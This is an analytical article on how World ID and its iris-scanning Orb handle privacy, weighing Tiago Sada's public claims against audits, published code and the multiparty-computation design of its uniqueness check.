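# Tiago Sada on how World ID protects privacy: the Orb, iris codes and zero-knowledge proofs

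## Who Tiago Sada is and what he says World ID does

World ID is a digital credential, stored on a phone, that lets a person show an app or website that they are a real human and have registered only once. Its developers want it to do this without revealing who the person is to the app or to themselves. To get the full version, a person stands in front of the Orb, a sphere roughly the size of a football that photographs the face and the irises, the coloured rings around the pupils. The company Tools for Humanity makes the Orb and develops World ID. Both are part of World, a project and network that was called Worldcoin until October 2024 and gives a cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who sign up. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Alex Blania, who runs Tools for Humanity, founded the project in 2019.

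Tiago Sada is the company's chief product officer and has explained the product in public since 2023. In late 2025 he told the business video channel theCUBE that he came to the United States from Mexico to study robotics, left halfway through to start a financial app, and met Altman in 2017 when the app went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. The app was Flinto, and the scooter company Grin later bought it, according to Blockworks' speaker biography, *Tiago Sada*. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out app as token launch looms*, from May 2023, gives his title as head of product, engineering and design, which some outlets shortened to "head of product"; by late 2025 he was chief product officer. When Blania was unexpectedly in hospital during the April 2026 launch of World ID 4.0, Sada took his place on stage, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV,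 AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Sada usually explains the cryptography only at a high level.

### The problem as Sada puts it

In Pantera Capital's April 2026 podcast *How World ID Is Redefining Internet Identity*, Sada says the internet is moving from mostly people with a few bots to mostly bots with a few people. (Pantera is an investment firm that led a $52.5 million purchase of WLD three months later.) He likes bots and does not think this shift is bad in itself, but he sees a problem where it matters that a human is on the other end, such as with political opinions on a social network, dating profiles, concert tickets, and large wire transfers ordered over video calls.

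Sada says the older filters no longer work. AI now solves CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that sites use to keep programs out, and email or phone verification is easy to cheat. He told theCUBE that when he ran his financial app, a fraudster could get past most of the firms that sold document checks by finding a picture of an identity card on Google, printing it and holding it up on a piece of cardboard. Generative AI has since made it easy to produce a convincing card and a matching fake face. Tawanda Mahere, who directs product for World ID, says that software for detecting fakes generally looks for traces in the pixels, and that fakers can keep improving their pixels.

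A site therefore needs proof, obtained elsewhere, that the visitor is human. In 2023 Sada compared the user's digital wallet to a passport and the Orb to an official who stamps it, with no personal information in the stamp. The comparison is slightly off, since a passport names its holder. A hand stamp from a ticket counter is closer, because it shows that the bearer has paid without giving a name. But a hand stamp doesn't stop someone from queueing twice, and much of World ID's system exists to prevent one person from verifying twice.

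### Human, unique, identified

The phrase "proof of human" conflates three claims. Proving that someone is human means showing that a live person is present, rather than a program or recording. Proving that someone is unique means showing that they have not already registered under another account. Without proof of uniqueness, a ticket scalper could pass the test for being human a thousand times and collect a thousand accounts. Proving who someone is means giving a name or something that leads to one. A bank needs to know who its customers are, but a concert promoter who wants to limit each fan to two tickets needs only proof of uniqueness.

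Asked on the Pantera podcast why Apple's Face ID was not good enough, Mahere replied that it establishes only that the person holding a phone is the same one who used it before. Face ID compares the face in front of the camera with the one the phone's owner enrolled, which is a one-to-one comparison. Someone with a thousand phones can enrol the same face on each and pass every time. To catch that person, a system has to compare each newcomer with everybody already registered, which is a one-to-many comparison.

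This difference matters for privacy. A one-to-one comparison can stay inside the phone because it needs only the owner's record, while a one-to-many comparison needs stored data from every earlier registrant, however carefully the camera is designed. Sada has at times blurred this point. In early 2024 he told the Spanish-language outlet CriptoNoticias that the Orb was fundamentally the same as Apple's Vision Pro headset, and that it could verify that a person was real and unique without data leaving the device. But the headset uses the iris to recognise its owner, which is a one-to-one comparison like Face ID. An Orb may well be able to detect a live human on its own, but it can't establish that the person is new without checking a record of the others.

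Some recent products built on World ID do involve the third claim, identity. World ID for Zoom went on general sale to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), its software compares the face image that the Orb took, a live selfie from the app and frames from the video call, and if all three match, a badge appears on the participant's tile. A check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. Sada says this lets people prove that they are who they claim to be. The match confirms only that the face on the call is the one the Orb photographed, and it doesn't supply a name. But colleagues on a work call know one another's names, so not everything developers build on World ID keeps the anonymity of the basic credential.

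### The case for biometrics

Sada presents the Orb as a last resort. He told theCUBE that nobody sets out wanting to build a new hardware device and distribute it around the world, and that the team first considered email, phone numbers, CAPTCHAs, identity documents and mathematical schemes in which people vouch for each other. In his view, documents can be forged, they exclude people, and they are not private, because checking one means seeing a name, a photograph, a date of birth and often an address.

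In early 2024 Sada said that more than half of the world's people have no ID. By late 2025 he was saying that more than half have no ID that can be digitally verified, a much weaker and more plausible claim. Tools for Humanity has also softened its position on identity documents in practice, and World ID now accepts them for a lower level of assurance.

That left biometrics, measurements of the body. Abrams (2023) reports in *Worldcoin's Head of Product* that in July 2023, the week the token launched, Sada said the project used the Orb instead of "know your customer" checks, the identity checks that banks run on new clients, because it was "the most private thing we could come up with". This ranks the Orb's privacy only against that of document checks and the other options the team had thought of. The ranking also depends on what one minds more, because the Orb asks for no name or address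 but measures a part of the body that its owner cannot change after a leak.

In early 2024 he made a different comparison, saying that the project was more private than Facebook, Google or TikTok. Those services learn a great deal about the people who use them every day, while World ID has no need to follow anyone's behaviour, so the claim has some merit. But none of the three requires an iris scan to join, and a person could accept Sada's ranking and still refuse to look into the Orb. He ended that interview by calling World ID the most private system the reader had ever used. In late 2025 he called it "likely one of the most private systems you've ever used in your life".

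Regulators have tended to ask whether the project needs the data at all, and a system can be more private than TikTok without meeting that test. In May 2024, as Torpey notes, the privacy commissioner in Hong Kong told the project to end its scans there, because it was gathering pictures of faces and eyes that it did not need.

Sada's weakest argument is that nothing sensitive can leak because an iris is hardly a secret. He told CriptoNoticias that anyone can take a photograph from Instagram and work out the iris code from it. If he is right about the photographs, anyone who obtained the project's stored codes could use a stranger's picture to check whether that person had registered, which would make the stored codes more sensitive. His premise does support a narrower point he made in the same answer, that the Orb is there to stop cheating. If pictures of eyes are easy to get, the system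 has to check that a living eye is in front of the lens.

### From the phone to the Orb and back

A new user first downloads an app, which creates a World ID on the phone. At this stage, the ID is like a passport without a stamp. The user then finds an Orb, perhaps in a shopping mall or a coffee shop. Newer Orbs are unattended. Sada estimates that the visit takes about half a minute. The Orb photographs the face and eyes, and a chip inside it checks whether a live human is present.

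Software converts the image of the iris into an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros that describes the pattern of the iris in a form computers can compare quickly. The project then runs a uniqueness check, which compares the new code with those of everyone already registered. If there is no match, the World ID on the phone becomes verified; otherwise, the person has already registered and gets no second credential. Since May 2024 the project has run this check by multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the underlying data. The Orb encrypts the pictures, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy, an arrangement the company calls Personal Custody.

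The user can now go to a dating app that checks whether accounts belong to real people. The phone sends the app a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true (here, that the holder has a verified World ID) and reveals nothing else. The phone also sends an app-specific identifier, which stays the same each time this person returns to the app but differs from one app to the next. An app that has banned someone can therefore recognise them when they try to open a new account, without needing their name. World plans to make money by charging apps a fee for these proofs.

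### Lighter checks, and how many people have passed them

People can get a World ID without an Orb scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists three ways to verify: a selfie, a government-issued ID and the Orb. The company rates them as low, medium and high assurance, and each app decides which level it requires. Sada says the selfie gives "light assurance" that an account is human, and he describes it as a way to bring people in and move them up to the Orb later. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that the company had renamed the checks by October 2026. Proof of Presence is a quick check by phone. Proof of Attributes confirms a detail such as age or nationality from a government credential. Proof of Human, which is meant to show that someone is a unique person, still requires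 an Orb.

All the user numbers come from the company. In April 2026 Sada told Pantera's podcast that almost 40 million people had joined the network and that roughly 18 million of them had verified with an Orb. The company's own count of Orb verifications that month was about 17.9 million. Only these people have been through the uniqueness check. Orb verifications had grown quickly, from 3.5 million in early 2024, according to Sada, to the 12 million that World announced in May 2025. Growth then seems to have slowed, or Sada had been rounding up, because in late 2025 he was already saying that the network was about to pass 40 million people, with close to 20 million verified by Orb.

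### Statements and the system of their day

Tools for Humanity has rebuilt large parts of World ID while Sada has been describing it, so what he said about one year's design may not be true of another's. In early 2024, he said there was nothing to hack because the project did not store the information. It still stored iris codes then, so his remark could at most have been true of the images. In the same interview, he said no country had banned the project or asked it to leave. But Kenya's "indefinite" pause on scans had been discussed the previous September when he appeared on TechCrunch's podcast Chain Reaction, in the episode *Are you a Worldcoin skeptic?* (2023), and Spain imposed a temporary ban shortly after the 2024 interview.

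Sada's latest statement on privacy, from October 2026, appears in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026). He compared public reaction to the Orb to the early days of Apple's fingerprint reader, which also took time to win trust, and said, "Everything is open source and auditable". The table lists his main interviews alongside the design they referred to.

| Date | Interview and main claim | Design at the time |
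|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Abrams: the Orb is the most private option the team found | The project stores iris codes and compares new ones with them |
| Early 2024 | CriptoNoticias: more private than Facebook, Google or TikTok | Stored iris codes, as in 2023 |
| After May 2024 | No major dated interview | Multiparty computation replaces direct comparison of stored codes |
| Late 2025 | theCUBE: only the user controls the data | A later version of multiparty computation; images go to the user's phone |
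| April 2026 | Pantera Capital: a "human passport" on the phone, with several levels of check | World ID 4.0 announced, with selfie checks and new measures against linking a person's data |
| October 2026 | Nusca: everything is open to audit | World ID 4.0, with a separate World ID app |

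## The Orb: what it captures, sends and deletes, and what open code can show

### A scan, step by step

A scan starts when the Orb reads a QR code displayed by the app on the user's phone. In August 2023, this code held an identifier for the user and a note of whether the user would let the project keep the pictures. Auditors from the security firm Trail of Bits examined the Orb that month and found no sign that it took anything else from the phone (Czarnota, Cygan and Leightcap, 2024, *Worldcoin Orb AppSec Code Review*).

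The Orb then has to find two eyes at about arm's length. A neural network estimates where they are from a wide-angle camera's image, and a small moving mirror points a telephoto camera at them. WorldDAO's *The Orb*, a copy of a chapter from the Worldcoin white paper, explains the reasons for this expensive arrangement. Phone cameras put too few pixels on the iris, and in ordinary light brown irises reflect little and the surface of the eye causes glare. The Orb therefore uses near-infrared light, which people can't see, and flashes it in time with the shutter to reduce the effects of sunlight and movement.

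Other sensors check that the eyes belong to a living person. They include a thermal camera and a depth camera, which times how long light takes to bounce back. The check has to be stricter than a phone's. A thief needs a copy of the owner's eye to unlock a phone with a fake, but an invented eye is enough to cheat the Orb if it looks alive and different from everyone who has registered.

Neural networks on the Orb's own processor check whether the person is real, and software on the same processor turns the iris picture into an iris code. The Orb then computes a short digest of the iris code, the user's identifier and its own device number. A secure element, a chip that creates a private key and never releases it, signs the digest. The server can then tell whether a code came from a genuine Orb or was made up by an attacker on a laptop. The signature identifies the device that sent the code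 but doesn't prove that the device followed the intended process.

In the 2023 version, the Orb sent the iris code to the company's servers in a single encrypted request, along with identifiers for the user, the Orb and its operator. The project now splits the code into secret shares. The Orb's last step is to delete the pictures. Its handling of them just before deletion changed in March 2024.

### The route of the pictures

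Until then, the Orb by default deleted the pictures after the scan, and nobody kept a copy. Users could opt in to giving the project their pictures to improve its software. If they did, the Orb encrypted the pictures with a key that could not decrypt them, stored them on its disk and uploaded them later.

Personal Custody replaced both arrangements. Coinspeaker's *Worldcoin Opens Up Orb Software to Public* (2024) dates the launch to 22 March. The project describes the new route in Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits*:

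1. The phone creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the company's server.
2. The server creates further keys for data that needs a second layer of encryption and passes the public keys to the Orb.
3. The Orb takes the pictures, encrypts them together with the data derived from them, signs the packages and sends them to the server. It then deletes its own copy.
4. The phone downloads the packages, and the server deletes them.

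The pictures pass through a company server in encrypted form on their way to the phone. Worldcoin says that neither it nor Tools for Humanity can decrypt them, because the private key never leaves the phone. Briefly holding encrypted pictures on a server is much less risky than holding unencrypted ones. But the protection depends on the Orb encrypting them with the phone's public key. A malicious server could substitute its own key unless the Orb can check the key against something it received directly from the phone, such as a fingerprint of the key in the QR code. Worldcoin doesn't explain in its post whether the Orb can do this.

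The second layer of encryption protects the files if someone breaks into the phone. Worldcoin doesn't say who keeps the private keys for it, but since the server creates them, the server presumably keeps them too. In that case, neither the phone nor the server can open those files alone. That qualifies Sada's statement in late 2025 that only the user controls the data, because the user can delete the files but may need the company's help to use some of them.

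By default, the Orb used to delete a user's pictures during the visit. With Personal Custody, the pictures stay on the user's phone, so the user can later prove with a selfie that they are the person the Orb photographed. Users who would have opted in to sending the project their pictures gain more privacy, because the Orb no longer offers that option.

Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), in force since 13 January 2026, says the pictures stay on the Orb only for the seconds that verification takes. It says the Orb signs and encrypts them, sends them to the phone and then permanently deletes them, and that the company retains nothing, so "you alone have a copy". The policy doesn't mention a server between the Orb and the phone, so it is unclear whether the pictures still pass through one. If they do, that claim is true only after the server deletes its encrypted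 copy.

### Sada on what the Orb keeps

In Sada's early 2024 interview with CriptoNoticias, he was asked whether biometric data stayed in the Orb's working memory, where a hacker might reach it. He replied that there was nothing to hack. That was mostly right about the device, which normally deleted the pictures straight after the scan. It was wrong for users who had opted in, because their encrypted pictures could stay on the Orb's disk until it uploaded them. Sada also did not address the seconds when every user's pictures are in memory.

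It doesn't hold for the whole system, and neither does his claim that no data left the device, because the Orb sent out an iris code at every sign-up.

In 2026 he said that the images go to the user's phone and that the Orb then deletes them. This matches the company's policy. It is also more careful than the earlier claim because he acknowledged that data leaves the Orb and said where the images end up, though he still addressed only the images.

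### The Trail of Bits audit

Sada told CriptoNoticias that many published audits proved his point. The most directly relevant one came out only days later. Tools for Humanity had commissioned it on behalf of the Worldcoin Foundation, which oversees the project. Three consultants spent a total of six engineer-weeks between 7 and 26 August 2023 examining version 3.0.10 of the Orb's software. They had the source code, the documentation and command-line access to two Orbs, one with development settings and one with production settings. The company had specially prepared the production Orb to allow this access, and says that Orbs in the field don't accept such logins.

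Czarnota and colleagues tested four of the company's claims. They found nothing to contradict the claim that, in the default flow, the Orb wrote no personal data to its disk and the only personal data it sent out was the iris code. They also confirmed that when users had opted in, the Orb encrypted their pictures in a way it could not reverse.

The company's third claim was that the Orb learned nothing from the phone beyond the QR code. The auditors found no breach of this either, but they assumed good intentions and did not search the devices for malware. On the last claim, about the iris code, the auditors believed that the Orb never wrote the code to disk and sent it in only one request. They also thought that a typical attacker couldn't read it in transit, because that would require control of one of two trusted certificates, from Amazon and Google.

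The audit produced 12 findings. The auditors came back in December 2023 to see what the company had fixed.

| Finding | Severity | Status in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory faults in the library that reads QR codes | High | Resolved |
| Scanner accepts other barcodes besides QR codes | Medium | Resolved |
| Weak settings for connections to servers | Medium | Partially resolved |
| Third-party build tools could change without notice | Medium | Resolved |
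| Orb can misreport its free disk space | Low | Resolved |
| User data could reach the disk if someone enabled swap space | Informational | Partially resolved |
| Expired access token in the source code | Informational | Resolved |
| Crash dumps, which copy memory to disk, not switched off | Informational | Resolved |
| Operating-system settings looser than they could be | Informational | Partially resolved |
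| Updater doesn't check the signature on its list of updates | Informational | Resolved |
| Malformed internal message can crash a program | Informational | Unresolved |
| Any process on the Orb can use certain internal channels | Undetermined | Unresolved |

That makes seven items resolved, three partially resolved and two unresolved. The firm's web page, Trail of Bits' *Worldcoin* (2023), gives the same counts, but a summary sentence in the full report gives five, five and two, which doesn't match the report's own table. The company marked both unresolved items as ones it would not fix.

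None of the 12 findings gave the auditors a direct way to break the Orb's privacy or security. The most serious was in ZBar, the library that read the QR codes. The auditors fed it malformed input and found faults that might help someone run their own program on an Orb by showing it a malicious barcode. They didn't try to build the attack. The company has since switched to a library written in Rust, a programming language that makes such faults much rarer. Still, the finding shows what is wrong with the claim that there is "nothing to hack", because even with no stored pictures, an attacker who controls an Orb could capture new ones as people use it.

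The press paid more attention to swap space, which is disk space that a computer uses when its memory runs short. The Orb had no swap space, so data could not leak that way. CriptoNoticias nevertheless took the finding as confirmation that a decision by the developers could leave users' data on the scanners permanently. The article describes the mechanism fairly but overstates the importance of a finding that the auditors rated as informational. Their general warning that a future change to the code could expose pictures or iris codes matters more. They advised the company to use tools that trace where such data goes.

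The audit's exclusions limit what it can show more than its findings do. The auditors did not aim to prove the claims definitively, vouch for any Orb in use or cover earlier or later versions of the software. They did not examine the hardware, the start-up software, the link to the secure element or the code on the company's servers. They and the company agreed to exclude attacks by malicious employees. The auditors also ran out of time to test the neural-network libraries and the thermal camera's software thoroughly.

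The audit was also becoming outdated when it was published. Perala (2024), in *Worldcoin’s Biometric Data Handling is Solid, Auditor Reports*, notes that by March 2024 the Orbs were running version 4.0.34. A week after that article, Personal Custody changed where the Orb's pictures go, so the audit's best-known result, that no pictures left the Orb by default, describes a design the project has abandoned. The security firm Least Authority has since audited other parts of World ID, including an upgrade for keeping biometric data on the phone, but no later audit of the Orb's own software seems to be public.

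### What the project has published

Sada told Abrams in July 2023 that "when a company says we're not evil, you should look at that twice". He said the project believed in "not being able to be evil", which was why its parts were meant to be open and verifiable. On this view, users don't have to trust the company's character because outsiders would catch it cheating, though that depends on what outsiders can see.

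By July 2023 the company had published most of the Orb's hardware designs, but it kept back the parts that detect tampering. Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, concluded that August that people could only partly build an Orb of their own. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, pointed out in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) that the licence was not truly open source. It stopped others from building their own versions for four years and banned uses the company considered unethical, such as mass surveillance.

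The core software followed on 22 March 2024, under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which let anyone copy and change the code. Shortly before, Sada had told CriptoNoticias that the Orb was open source. At that point, the hardware files and iris-recognition software were public but the core software was not, according to Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code*. The released version lacked the code for fraud checks.

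Worldcoin's notes for developers, *How we do open source*, openly describe what is missing from the public code. Its engineers work on a private version of the main program and make the public version by deleting the anti-fraud code by hand, so the public version is less up to date. When the notes were written, the updater, the code for the processor's secure area and the repository that assembles the complete operating system were also private. An outsider could therefore read much of the Orb's software but could not assemble the complete system that an Orb runs.

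In 2026 Sada listed the hardware, firmware, multiparty computation system, proofs and developer kits as open source, and in October he said that "everything" was. The record best supports a weaker claim on the website of his company, Tools for Humanity, that "Much of the Orb is open-source". A timeline further down the page, however, lists the Orb 2.0 as launching "completely open sourced" in 2023.

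The company has a reasonable argument for withholding some code, because publishing the fraud checks would help people fool them. But those checks process pictures of users, so they also affect privacy. WorldDAO's *Hardware*, another chapter of the white paper, describes the project's answer, which is to put closed code in a software "jail". Open code around the fraud check would pass it the pictures and prevent it from saving or sending them. Outsiders could then verify the jail without seeing the closed code.

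### From published code to a particular Orb

Even if the company published every line of code, someone using an Orb would still have to trust that the device runs that code. For example, according to the Trail of Bits audit, the Orb's main program had an optional feature that wrote iris codes to a log. Production versions left it off, but a build setting determined whether the same source code produced an Orb that logged iris codes.

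Reproducible builds would close part of this gap. Anyone could compile the public code and get exactly the same file the company installs on its Orbs, so a hidden change would show up as a mismatch. At the time of the white paper, WorldDAO still classed reproducible builds as research. Closed components, including some from the chip maker Nvidia, are an obstacle.

A user would also need to know that the file is on the Orb in front of them. The white paper proposes attestation, in which the app sends the Orb a random challenge, and the Orb signs it with keys locked in its hardware and reports its software version. This could expose a counterfeit Orb, but it would not protect users from the people who approve the software, because an Orb running a malicious version with a valid signature would pass. The project lists this among the remaining risks, along with flaws or back doors in the chips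 and manufacturers skipping steps when they install the keys.

The same limit applies to secure boot, which the Orb already had. It makes the device refuse software without an approved signature, but it doesn't stop whoever holds the signing key from approving other software. At the time of the white paper, Tools for Humanity also used a remote-access tool to repair broken Orbs. That may be harmless, but it makes it more important that the audit excluded malicious employees from its scope.

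A more direct test would be for inspectors to read the Orb's storage through a port and compare the contents with the public code. This could fail if the Orb secretly started from a second memory chip, so the project suggests taking apart some randomly chosen devices. It had also started a private bug bounty, which pays invited researchers for flaws they report, and planned to open it to the public later. Bounties help find mistakes in the code that researchers can see, but a visitor can't use them to check what a given Orb is running.

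Tools for Humanity says on *orb hardware*, the page for its hardware files, that it wants to provide transparency and, "eventually, the ability to verify our claims". Its current description of the Orb mentions open code and a secure element but no check that a visitor could run. By Sada's own standard, then, openness has made it easier to catch the company if it lies, but the company could still lie.

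### Buterin's objection and the project's reply

Buterin's main worry about the hardware was that it could be used to create fake people. Nobody outside can confirm that an Orb has no back doors, he argued, so even with perfect software the Worldcoin Foundation could create as many false identities as it liked. Letting other companies make Orbs would reduce the dependence on one firm, but then a single dishonest or hacked manufacturer could do the same. Outsiders also have a reason to try, because someone who gets inside an Orb can generate fake sign-ups and collect cryptocurrency for them, according to the abstract of a talk on the Orb's security at a Chaos Computer Club event in December 2023.

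The project concedes most of this. WorldDAO says that no hardware is provably secure and that the protocol should not depend on secure hardware. The project instead aims to make fraud easy to detect and undo. A public register would list the approved Orbs, and inspectors would visit them to confirm that each one exists, is at its reported location and has verified about as many people as the records show. The project could also pay randomly chosen users to verify again at a different Orb. If, say, a third of the users from most Orbs came back but none from one Orb did, that Orb had probably issued World IDs to people who don't exist. Each World ID would carry a private record of the Orb that issued it, so the project could cancel the IDs from a compromised Orb. Real users whose IDs were cancelled could verify again.

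Some of this, such as third-party audits of operations, existed when the project wrote the white paper, but much was still planned. Buterin compared the inspections to those of the international agency that monitors nuclear sites, and thought that even a very imperfect version could greatly reduce the number of fake Orbs. That seems right for false identities, because they leave records that someone can count and cancel.

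It helps much less with privacy. Buterin thought special hardware could protect privacy quite well, but his point about back doors applies to pictures as much as to identities. An Orb could secretly copy every face and iris and still pass all of these checks, because it would be in the right place, issue the right number of World IDs and give its users working credentials. To catch it, someone would have to inspect the device itself. *The Orb's Eye* (Annett, Keagle and Giordano, 2025), an essay from the US National Defense University, comes close to this by calling for mandatory, regular attempts to break into Orbs, including their hardware and firmware. It also calls for cryptographic proof that the data is gone, which is harder to provide, since proof that one copy no longer exists can't rule out another.

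## Checking for duplicates: from stored iris codes to secret shares

### Comparing two iris codes

The uniqueness check needs a stored record of everyone who has registered. Since 2023, the project has greatly changed what it keeps in that record and who can read it.

Two scans of the same eye almost never give the same 12,800 bits, because the pupil widens, the light changes, or an eyelash covers part of the iris. The software also produces a mask, a second string that marks the bits it could not read reliably. To compare two codes, it ignores the bits marked in either mask and calculates the fraction of the remaining bits that differ. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in roughly half their bits. If the fraction is below a set threshold, the system treats the codes as coming from the same eye. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure as World ID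 used it but doesn't give the threshold.

A tilted head rotates the iris pattern, so the system tries each new code at 31 slightly different rotations. For two eyes, that makes 62 codes to compare with the database for every person who signs up.

Websites protect passwords by storing only a hash, a scrambled digest that nobody can easily turn back into the password. Hashes don't work for iris codes because two scans of the same eye produce slightly different codes, and changing one bit of the input changes the whole hash. A server comparing the hashes could not tell that the codes were nearly alike. Ordinary encryption has the same drawback. Until May 2024, the project compared the codes in readable form.

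### How much an iris code gives away

Sada claims that anyone can get an iris code from an Instagram photo. The project's own reasons for giving the Orb a telephoto lens and near-infrared light suggest that such photos usually aren't good enough. A sharp close-up of a pale eye might yield a partly usable code, but a typical selfie probably wouldn't. CriptoNoticias accepts Sada's claim without citing any test of it.

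There is better evidence about what someone could do with a stolen code. The same article describes a 2012 study in which researchers at the Autonomous University of Madrid built iris images from stored codes. Commercial recognition systems accepted the fakes 80% of the time. The Orb looks for signs of a living eye, so these fakes might not fool it, but a scanner with weaker checks could let an impostor in. *Privacy-Preserving Iris Recognition* (Karakosta, Alhedaithy and Knottenbelt, 2026) adds that someone with a leaked code could search other databases for it and link a person's activities across services.

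Sada's argument also leaves out scale. Extracting one person's iris pattern from a photo, even if it works, is very different from holding millions of iris codes ready to search.

### The central database and its deletion

The Worldcoin Foundation originally hosted the codes in one central database, according to TACEO, an Austrian cryptography company that helped build its replacement. TACEO cites the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had warned that a large collection of real iris codes could be valuable and risky even without names attached. Bloemen and colleagues also mention that whoever holds such a database could use it to discriminate against ethnic groups, and that a leak would do more harm if someone linked it to other data.

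According to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to set 'new standard' in data protection* (2024), the Worldcoin Foundation announced in May 2024 that it had moved the iris codes to a system based on multiparty computation and had "securely deleted" the old system, including its codes. The foundation cited no outside check.

The foundation's data protection officer, Jannick Preiwisch, said it had deleted the codes "by permanently encrypting them" into shares. The project says it no longer has readable codes, but it has kept the information in them. The protection now depends on how the project splits that information and who holds the shares.

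### Splitting a secret

Suppose one position in an iris code holds the secret value 1. Working modulo 17 keeps the numbers small, because counting returns to 0 after 16. A random slope, say 5, gives the line 1 + 5x, which equals the secret at x = 0. At x = 1, 2 and 3, its heights are 6, 11 and 16. Each of three servers receives one of these heights, called a share.

The first server holds only the line's value at point 1, which is 6. If the secret is 1, the slope must be 5; if it is 0, the slope must be 6; and if it is 10, the slope must be 13. Every possible secret fits with exactly one slope, and because the slope was random, the share gives no reason to prefer one secret over another. No amount of computing power changes this, which is why the foundation says the method withstands quantum computers.

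Two servers together can work out the secret. The line rises from 6 at point 1 to 11 at point 2, so its slope is 5 and its value at point 0, the secret, is 1.

In 2026 Sada compared the idea to mixing some colours of paint, cutting up the result and handing the pieces to different universities. The comparison shows clearly why one piece is useless, but it leaves out collusion. In the example above, two universities could recover the secret by combining their pieces.

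### Comparing codes that nobody can read

The servers still have to work out how many bits differ. Bloemen and colleagues make this easier by rewriting each bit as a number: 1 for an unset bit, −1 for a set bit and 0 for an unusable one. Multiplying two codes position by position then gives 1 where they agree, −1 where they differ and 0 where either mask rules the position out. The sum of these products, called the dot product, is the number of agreements minus the number of differences. The fraction that differ follows from it:

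differing fraction = ½ × (1 − dot product ÷ usable bits)

If 8 of 10 usable bits agree and 2 differ, the dot product is 6 and the differing fraction is ½ × (1 − 6/10), or 0.2.

Servers can compute a dot product from shares alone. Suppose the newcomer's value is 1, with the shares 6, 11 and 16 as before. The stored value is −1, or 16 modulo 17, and a slope of 3 gives it the shares 2, 5 and 8. Each server multiplies its own two shares, and the results modulo 17 are 12, 4 and 9. These lie on a curve instead of a line, so finding the curve's starting point takes all three. The starting point is 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 9 = 33, which is 16 modulo 17, or −1, the correct product of 1 and −1.

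In practice, each server adds up its own products over the whole code before the servers combine their results, instead of combining them at each position. The amount of data they exchange therefore doesn't grow with the code's length. For a database of a million codes, this cuts the traffic from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes.

The real system works modulo 65,536, which suits computer chips but makes it impossible to divide by even numbers. Recovering the toy secret from points 1 and 3 requires dividing by 2. Bloemen and colleagues solve this with a larger number system, called a Galois ring, that has enough usable points for three servers.

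In their design, the servers also keep the dot product secret. They compare it with the threshold while it is still in shares and reveal only whether there is a match. If they revealed exact distances, someone could submit a code, flip one bit, submit it again and learn the stored bit from whether the distance rose or fell. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists "avoiding plaintext Hamming distances" among the benefits of the newer AMPC system, which suggests that an earlier version exposed distances to at least one party.

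Bloemen and colleagues give two protocols. The first hides the codes but reveals the masks to the servers, while the second, which they chose for deployment, hides both. Both protocols assume an honest majority, meaning that at most one of the three servers is dishonest. They also assume that this server is semi-honest, so it follows the protocol but may try to extract information from the data it receives.

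Speed had been the main obstacle to using such methods on millions of people. A single processor core managed about 690,000 comparisons a second. With eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors for each of the three parties, the rate rose to 4.29 billion. The system could then check 32 people against 4.2 million stored codes in just under two seconds. Most of that time went to the threshold step, which needs many rounds of messages. Crowdfund Insider gives a much lower figure for AMPC, 50 million comparisons a second, but World may be counting pairs of people instead of pairs of codes. If each pair of people requires 62 code comparisons, 4.29 billion code comparisons would cover about 69 million pairs of people.

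The main alternative is homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server compute on encrypted data. Karakosta and colleagues tried it on iris codes and got nearly the same accuracy as with unencrypted ones, but each comparison took about 120,000 times as much computing. Homomorphic encryption would also still require trust, because someone has to hold the key that decrypts the results.

### From two nodes to three

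The project seems to have launched a simpler version first, in May 2024, with only two servers, or nodes. Least Authority's *MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Security Audit Report* (2024), finished on 4 April, covers this version before it went into production. The messages carrying the shares were unencrypted, so an eavesdropper who intercepted both shares could have rebuilt an iris code. The software followed its specification, but the specification was informal and there was no security proof. The auditors assumed the design was secure and did not examine it.

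Before the launch about six weeks later, the developers updated vulnerable software libraries and fixed a possible division by zero. They had planned to encrypt the messages in version 2. It is unclear whether they added encryption in time for the launch, and Least Authority did not start reviewing version 2 until 31 July.

Version 2 has three nodes, hides the masks and encrypts the traffic. Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Second Review) Security Audit Report* (2024) reports no errors in how version 2 implements the main algorithms. The design by Bloemen and colleagues includes a step that merges all the yes-or-no results into one, but version 2 omits this step, so the nodes may learn which stored entry matched.

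The auditors were more concerned about the semi-honest assumption. Hackers could take over a node even if its operator is honest, and the auditors warned that one malicious node is enough to compromise the whole protocol. They recommended either a protocol that withstands malicious nodes or some way to make nodes follow the protocol, such as secure hardware. TACEO had estimated that the first option could increase some of the communication about eightfold. The project stayed with the semi-honest version, though it told the auditors it was considering secure hardware.

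A third review, Least Authority's *SMPC Protocol (Third Review) Security Audit Report* (2025), found no problems in later changes to version 2, which included a faster database search and the ability to delete a person's iris record.

### Who runs the nodes

The foundation's May 2024 announcement said that "multiple parties" held the shares but didn't name them. The best evidence of who they were comes from the second review later that year, when the developers told Least Authority that Worldcoin and Tools for Humanity ran two of the three nodes and that they had not yet chosen an operator for the third. Since any two nodes can rebuild the codes, these two closely connected organisations could have done so on their own. The arrangement would have stopped a thief who broke into one node, but it gave users little protection from the project itself.

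The current arrangement is much better. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists four operators as of June 2025: the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node.

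| Period | Who held the data | How many must cooperate to rebuild a code |
|---|---|---|
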